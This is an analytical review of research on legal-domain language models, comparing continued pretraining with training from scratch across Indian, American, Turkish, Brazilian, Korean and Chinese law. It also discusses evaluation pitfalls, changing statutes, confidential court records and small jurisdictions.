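Paul, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain*, collected 5.4 million Indian legal documents, or about 27 gigabytes of English text. Most were court decisions from 1950 to 2019, and the collection also included 1,113 acts of the central government.

The team continued pretraining two existing legal encoders on this text for 300,000 steps each. LegalBERT, originally trained on European, British and American legal text, became InLegalBERT. CaseLawBERT, originally trained mainly on American court decisions, became InCaseLawBERT. The team also trained a third encoder, CustomInLawBERT, from random parameters for 700,000 steps. It had its own vocabulary because Indian judgments use words such as "lathi" (a stick) and "daroga" (a constable).

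The researchers then fine-tuned every encoder on the same five tasks. Two were to find which sections of the Indian Penal Code or articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were relevant to the facts of a case. Two more were to label the sentences of Indian and British judgments as facts, arguments, ruling and so on. The last was to predict whether India's Supreme Court accepted an appeal. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

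| Encoder | Indian statutes | European human rights | Indian judgments | British judgments | Indian appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (general text) | 59.1 | 73.0 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 71.1 |
| LegalBERT | 63.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 78.2 |
| InLegalBERT | 64.6 | 75.9 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 83.1 |
| CaseLawBERT | 64.5 | 72.9 | 68.0 | 59.7 | 82.4 |
| InCaseLawBERT | 64.4 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 60.9 | 82.8 |
| CustomInLawBERT (from scratch) | 64.3 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 60.6 | 79.6 |

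Training on Indian legal text improved LegalBERT on all five tasks, including the European and British ones. CaseLawBERT gained little overall, and nothing on the tasks covering Indian statutes and European human rights.

Most of the advantage over general BERT came from foreign legal text. On Indian appeals, CaseLawBERT scored 11.2 points higher than BERT, and the Indian training added only 0.4. American legal text helped more here than in the LegalLAMA tests, where training on American court decisions gave an encoder almost no knowledge of EU legal terms. Those tests depended on knowledge of the terms themselves. Here the encoders were also fine-tuned on thousands of labelled Indian cases, so they mainly needed to be able to process judgments, which are written in a similar way in both countries.

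The comparison with training from scratch is weak because the training budgets were unequal. Counting their earlier training, InLegalBERT had 1.3 million steps and InCaseLawBERT 2.3 million, against 700,000 for CustomInLawBERT. CustomInLawBERT's lower scores may therefore come from shorter training. However, a developer who can download LegalBERT only has to run the new training. Adapting an encoder took about 20 days on one graphics processor, compared with about 50 for training from scratch, and gave higher scores.

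The scores on appeals also overstate what the encoders could do for a lawyer, because the input was the whole judgment, including the judges' reasoning, except for the final decision. At identifying the structure of Indian judgments, an older and simpler method that used sentence vectors learned from Indian Supreme Court documents had scored 82.1, 13 points more than InLegalBERT. Paul and colleagues suspect that 50 labelled judgments were too few to fine-tune the larger encoders well.

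### Starting from a stronger general encoder

Earlier studies fairly consistently found that specialised encoders did best when trained from scratch with a specialised vocabulary. Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, repeated the comparison with ModernBERT, a newer general encoder trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 500 times as much text as the original BERT. They continued its pretraining on 8.3 million American court opinions (13 billion words) and also trained the same architecture from scratch on those opinions, using a legal vocabulary.

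The table shows results for the smaller of the two encoder sizes tested. The first task was to sort Supreme Court opinions by topic, and the second was to choose the correct summary of what a cited case decided. The other two columns show how often the encoder's top ten search results included the right passage, first for passages that judges cited and then for passages that help answer a bar exam question.

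| Encoder | Topic (F1) | Cited decision (F1) | Passage cited by a judge (%) | Passage for a bar exam question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 65.3 | 74.8 | 70.6 | 2.6 |
| Adapted to court opinions | 67.5 | 76.1 | 71.5 | 5.3 |
| Trained on them from scratch | 63.4 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 6.5 |

On the first two tasks, the encoder trained from scratch did no better overall than ModernBERT without any legal training. It was the best of the three at search, perhaps because exact legal vocabulary helps in search. At the larger size, however, the adapted encoder found more of the passages on both search tasks, with 74.8 and 11.8 percent, compared with 73.4 and 10.5 percent for the one trained from scratch.

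A legal vocabulary also saves fewer tokens than it used to, at least in English. ModernBERT's tokenizer uses only 1.9 percent more tokens than the legal tokenizer for a Supreme Court opinion.

ModernBERT had trained on far more text in total, and Stammbach and Henderson do not rule out that a model trained from scratch would catch up if it had a larger legal corpus. But few countries could assemble one. The United States has one of the world's largest bodies of published case law, and 13 billion words of it were not enough for a model trained from scratch to catch up.

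The advantage of legal training shrank when the encoders could process more of each document. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same as the original BERT's, the adapted encoder scored 4.7 points higher than ModernBERT on topics. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, long enough for most opinions, both improved and the gap fell to 2.2 points. General training had still not made legal text redundant, since ModernBERT scored slightly below the best older legal encoder (65.9) even with the longer limit.

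The American training also made the larger adapted encoder worse at European human rights terms in a fill-in-the-blank test, although it was the best at American legal terms and crimes. Training text for a country that applies treaties or EU law alongside its own statutes should therefore include them too.

### Two Turkish projects

Training a model on Turkish court decisions teaches it Turkish as well as Turkish law. The company NewmindAI trained two encoders from scratch on 112.7 billion tokens (Uğur, Göksu and colleagues, 2026, *Mecellem Models*). About 3.5 billion of those tokens, or 3 percent, came from decisions of the Court of Cassation and the Council of State, Türkiye's highest ordinary and administrative courts. Another 9.6 billion came from academic theses, and most of the rest was general web text.

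The team trained six versions of the smaller encoder on successive versions of the corpus, then tuned each for search. The score for finding Turkish regulations, contracts and court decisions rose from 38.1 for the first version to 47.5 for the fifth. The later corpora contained more legal text, but they were also larger and better filtered, so legal text may not explain the whole gain. The sixth version predicted masked words better than the fifth but scored only 41.9 on legal search. The team therefore chose between versions by testing them on search.

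*HukukBERT* (Öztürk, Türkoğlu and Buz-Yalug, 2026) instead adapted an existing encoder, a general Turkish BERT, by training it for 19 hours on 19 gigabytes of text, nearly all of it legal. The adapted model has a new vocabulary of 48,000 tokens, which encoded a line of legal text in 4.82 tokens on average. The starting model needed 5.16, despite its larger vocabulary of 128,000, and TabiBERT, a newer general Turkish encoder, needed 7.38. A legal vocabulary therefore seems more useful in Turkish, which builds long words from many suffixes, than in English.

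The test of legal knowledge consisted of 750 sentences, each with a missing legal term. HukukBERT filled in 84.4 percent correctly, compared with 71.9 percent for its starting model and 68.1 percent for TabiBERT. In one sentence, the missing term was the name for the property that passes to the heirs as a whole when someone dies. The general encoders favoured "miras", the everyday word for inheritance, while HukukBERT gave "tereke", the legal term for the estate.

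NewmindAI's larger encoder also predicted "tereke" correctly and scored 78.8 percent overall, although it has more than three times as many parameters as HukukBERT. This is weak evidence that adaptation works better than training from scratch, because the two projects also used different text and vocabularies, and HukukBERT was trained on a task similar to the test. Its developers often masked words from a list of more than 40,000 legal terms during training, then used language models to write the test sentences.

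A more practical test required models to divide court decisions into sections such as claim, reasoning and ruling. HukukBERT placed every boundary correctly in 92.8 percent of documents, compared with 84.3 percent for its starting model. All the published pass rates are consistent with a test set of 83 documents, which would make the difference only seven documents. An older Turkish legal encoder did slightly worse than the general encoder, so legal training does not guarantee an improvement.

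Uğur and colleagues at NewmindAI also adapted two of the smallest generative models in the then-recent Qwen 3 family, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained each on more than 220 billion tokens of Turkish legal, academic and web text, mixed with some English, mathematics and code. Perplexity on Turkish legal text fell from 9.22 to 5.24 for the smaller model and from 7.65 to 4.88 for the larger. They did not train a comparison model on general Turkish alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the legal text.

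### Legal text compared with general text

In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, a Brazilian team, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), compared training on Portuguese legal text with training on a broader set of Portuguese web pages. They used a classifier to select 8.4 billion tokens of legal text from 58 billion tokens of web pages. They then continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 at four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one copy once on all the pages and another seven times on the legal pages, so both used the same amount of computation.

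They tested the models on 478 questions from Brazil's bar exams of 2023 and 2024. For each question, they calculated

perplexity = 1 / (probability the model gave to the correct letter)

and averaged the results. A model that always gave the correct letter a probability of one half would score 2, and one that spread its probability evenly over four options would score 4. Lower is better.

At every size, the model trained on legal pages had a lower perplexity than the one trained on all pages. The classifier might have picked better-written pages, so the team also tested the models on Portuguese exams in other subjects. The models trained on all pages did better on those exams, which suggests that the legal content caused the gain on the bar exam.

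The 1.5-billion-parameter legal model reached its lowest perplexity after 33.6 billion tokens, or four passes through the legal text. The 14-billion-parameter legal model reached its lowest after 12.6 billion tokens, or one and a half passes, while its counterpart trained on all pages needed 4.3 times as many tokens to reach its own. Malaquias Junior and colleagues conclude that legal training becomes more efficient as models grow. But the ratio compares the tokens each model needed to reach its own lowest perplexity, not the tokens both needed to reach the same perplexity. The larger legal model may have learned what it could from a small corpus sooner.

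Perplexity is also an imperfect substitute for exam marks. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 1 percent scores 100 on that question, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. A model could lower its perplexity a great deal by becoming less confident in its mistakes, without getting any more questions right. The study is good evidence that domestic legal text teaches a model something that general text in the same language does not, but it does not show how many more questions the model would answer correctly. Qwen 2.5 was current when the team began, but Alibaba has since released several newer generations.

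### A tiny model for one court

A few developers have trained generative legal models from scratch. Ayn, a model for Indian law, has 88 million parameters and took 185 hours to train on a single graphics processor. Niyogi, Gaussier and Bhattacharya (2026) compared it in *AYN* with general models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They report that it outperformed models up to 80 times larger at predicting judgments and rivalled models up to 30 times larger at summarising cases.

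Results for an earlier version show why such comparisons need care. In *PARAMANU-AYN*, Niyogi and Bhattacharya (2024) trained a 97-million-parameter model on 38,222 decisions of India's Supreme Court, the constitution and the penal code, which together contain 143 million words. Training used about 26 billion tokens, so the run must have repeated the same text about a hundred times.

This version correctly predicted whether the Supreme Court would accept an appeal 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.8 percent for Google's Gemini Pro and 50.3 percent for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. With only two possible outcomes, all three were close to guessing. The small model's training text covered the same court's cases up to the end of 2023, with the decisions left in, so it probably contained some of the answers. On MMLU's professional law questions, which are mostly American, the model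 scored 23.7 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The 88-million-parameter Ayn may well be better than its predecessor. But general models with up to 8 billion parameters are far weaker than the models that lead the Swiss and German law exams, so outperforming them would not make Ayn a good choice for legal advice. A model this small is more useful where cost matters most, such as sorting or summarising large numbers of cases on an ordinary computer.

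### Korean and Chinese legal assistants

LegalMidm, from Korea University and the telecoms company KT, starts from a much stronger base model than Ayn. *LEGALMIDM* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) continues the pretraining of Mi:dm 2.0, KT's 11.5-billion-parameter Korean and English model, on about 770 million tokens of Korean legal text and 1.57 billion of general Korean, then tunes it on examples of six legal tasks. Law graduates, practitioners and attorneys helped write the examples. The next table compares LegalMidm with four larger models on 100 new examples of each task. GPT-4o scored the answers, apparently out of ten, and word overlap measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer.

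| Model | Multiple choice (% correct) | Open questions (mark) | Five written tasks (average mark) | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalMidm, 11.5 billion parameters | 65 | 6.10 | 7.87 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 26 | 6.18 | 7.80 | 30.6 |
| EXAONE 3.5, 32 billion | 27 | 6.49 | 7.60 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 40 | 5.78 | 7.70 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 45 | 5.50 | 7.50 | 25.6 |

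LegalMidm led by a wide margin in word overlap but only slightly in marks, which suggests that it mainly learned to write in the style of the reference answers. On open questions, the task closest to giving advice, it came third. Its lead on multiple choice is too large to be due to chance, but the developers had tuned it on about 3,000 questions from the same collection.

In a separate test, LegalMidm's average mark was 7.65, compared with 6.99 for the assistant version of its own base model. Both the continued pretraining and the tuning contributed to that gain, and the paper does not report how much each added. Adding general Korean text to the pretraining gave better legal results than legal text alone, which fits the earlier evidence on replay. The four models LegalMidm was compared with all date from 2024, so the comparison does not show how it would perform against current models.

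The Chinese project compared its model with even older ones. In *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted Baichuan, a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model from 2023, by training it on 200 gigabytes of text, a fifth of it legal. They tuned it on 100,000 instructions and connected it to a library of laws, cases and textbooks. LuWen correctly answered 18 percent of 2,108 questions from China's judicial exam. Four general Chinese models from about 2023 scored between 0 and 11 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 22 percent.

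LuWen did much better when people graded its written answers. On 50 questions that asked for the relevant articles of law, it scored 84 out of 100, compared with 38 for GPT-3.5 and 44 for a version of Baichuan tuned only on legal examples. The team attributes the higher score to the continued pretraining. However, LuWen's design also includes the library, which would be particularly useful for finding the right article. The experiment did not test the pretraining and the library separately.

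### Learning the law or looking it up

A ministry could instead leave the model as it is and use a search program to add the relevant statutes to each prompt. A fair test would compare the same model with training on domestic law, with the statutes, with both, and with neither.

Uğur and colleagues came closest to this with their Turkish models. They asked the models 116 legal questions and included the first 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 tokens of a reference text in the prompt. A reward model trained on Turkish legal answers scored the responses for accuracy, citations, depth and language. With 20 tokens or fewer, the adapted models scored clearly higher than the originals. The gap narrowed as the models received more of the text, and at 100 tokens the original 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the adapted one.

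This suggests that legal training adds less when the model's input already includes the relevant text, much as it did for ModernBERT when the encoder could process whole opinions. The evidence is indirect because the researchers supplied the beginning of a reference text, while a real search program might return the wrong statute. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also kept its advantage at 100 tokens, so the weakest models may still need legal training.

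Research on Indian appeals supports both putting domestic law in the prompt and training models on it. In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024), language models predicted outcomes better when the prompt included statutes, precedents, arguments and lower-court rulings as well as the facts. Encoders trained on Indian law, such as InLegalBERT, also did better than general ones. However, the prompts added information about the case along with the law, so the improvement may not come from the law alone. The two experiments also used different kinds of model, so they don't show which approach works better.

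Giving models the right statutes helped only slightly in the German practice exams, and in *CROSSLEX* small models' citations improved more from fine-tuning on the same legal issues than from search. Legal training may therefore help partly by giving models practice in using rules, which the text of a statute cannot provide.

Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write questions and answers from Korean statutes, then trained a model on them in three formats. When the training prompts contained only the question, the model later answered 64 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly. Adding the statute to the training prompts gave 65 percent and slightly better marks on open questions. Training the model to write out the statute after its answer gave only 56 percent. Each figure comes from only 100 questions.

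Domestic legal text clearly helps models find the relevant law. Training on American court opinions raised the share of bar exam questions for which the larger ModernBERT found the right passage in its first ten results from 5.7 to 11.8 percent, though the search still failed for almost nine questions in ten. A ministry might therefore get more from training a small search encoder on its own law than from adapting the large model that writes the answers. This would also leave the large model's general skills intact and let the ministry replace that model when a better one comes out.

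### When the law changes

Training on old cases can teach a model law that no longer applies. India replaced its Penal Code in July 2024. Section 302 of the old code set the punishment for murder. In the new code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, that punishment is in section 103, and section 302 concerns words meant to wound religious feelings. The Indian judgments that Paul and colleagues collected end in 2019, so an encoder trained on them would still associate section 302 with murder.

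A model needs to know both the old and the new law and when each applies, because courts still apply the old code to crimes committed before the change. Deleting the old law from the training text would therefore not solve the problem. HukukBERT's corpus includes about 0.15 gigabytes of repealed Turkish legislation, and its much larger collection of past decisions must also apply many rules that have since changed. Labelling legal documents with their dates might help slightly, as country labels on news articles did in *MAPLE*, but that experiment did not test dates.

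When China adopted its Civil Code, Wu and colleagues compiled a dictionary of old legal terms and their replacements and used it to update LuWen's tuning examples. Replacing terms works when a rule gets a new name but not when its content changes, as with the outdated answer on Swiss arbitration in *LEXam*.

The cost of retraining was one reason for adding a library. When a law changes, someone can update one document in the library that day, whereas retraining takes time and may not fully remove the old rule. The library must also keep old versions, with the dates on which they applied, and the search program has to choose between them. For law that changes often, such as tax rates or benefit levels, looking it up is much safer than relying on retraining.

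### Court records that cannot be published

The legal text that developers can easily collect is not typical of a country's disputes. Of the 29 courts in Paul and colleagues' corpus, only two were district courts, where most cases begin. Court of Cassation decisions made up 16 of the 27 gigabytes of text that HukukBERT's developers first collected. They later cut the decisions to 3.5 gigabytes so that the model would not learn mainly from appeals. Disputes over evictions and dismissals that end in a settlement or an unpublished local judgment are largely missing from such collections.

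A court could provide its unpublished records, but they contain the names, illnesses and finances of people who never agreed to their use in training. Even public judgments raise this concern. Ayn's developers acknowledge on its download page, Gyan AI's *ayn 88M hf*, that they did not anonymise the court cases they trained it on. A model that trains on the same case many times is more likely to reproduce parts of it, including names. If a court later seals a case, the developers cannot easily remove it from a finished model, and certainly not from copies others have downloaded.

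A court that keeps confidential records in a searchable library can control who sees each record and delete it when necessary. It can also run a small model on its own computers. Stammbach and Henderson note that American public defenders who send case files to a commercial model might lose legal privilege, the protection that keeps such material from the other side. For confidential work, the choice may be between a small adapted model and no model, so comparisons with the strongest commercial models matter less.

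### Small jurisdictions

Case law supplies most of the text in these projects, so small countries have less to train on. A country of one million people needs a tax code and a tenancy law just as a country of 85 million does, but its courts decide far fewer cases. After removing duplicates, HukukBERT's developers had 24.6 gigabytes of text, only 0.31 gigabytes of it legislation. They increased legislation to about 4.7 gigabytes in the final mixture, apparently by repeating it roughly fifteen times. They did not test whether the repetition helped, and the Brazilian models stopped improving after one and a half to four passes through their legal text.

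Training from scratch on law alone is therefore unrealistic for a small jurisdiction. Even India's 27 gigabytes probably contain only about 7 billion tokens, whereas from-scratch models needed at least 144 billion to catch up in the experiments on general text. A developer could add general text, as NewmindAI did, but would then be paying to train a new language model for the sake of a small amount of legal text.

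Adapting a model that has already learned a related legal system is more promising. Training on American case law gave CaseLawBERT most of the knowledge required for Indian appeals, so a small common-law country could start from an encoder trained on a larger common-law country's decisions. A small amount of local text may then help considerably, as it did for Canadian criminal law in the LegalLAMA tests. The model may also learn the larger country's rules and apply them by mistake, so the local text should cover the points on which the two systems differ.

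Small jurisdictions also lack tests for legal language models. Even in Türkiye, a large country, the HukukBERT project had to create its own because Turkish law had no standard one. The Korean team needed six people with law degrees, four legal professionals and two attorneys to prepare about 16,000 examples for training and testing. A small country could begin with a few hundred questions written by its own lawyers, covering recent changes in the law and areas where its rules differ from its neighbours'. Before paying for any training, it could use these questions to test a strong general model, with and without the statutes in the prompt.
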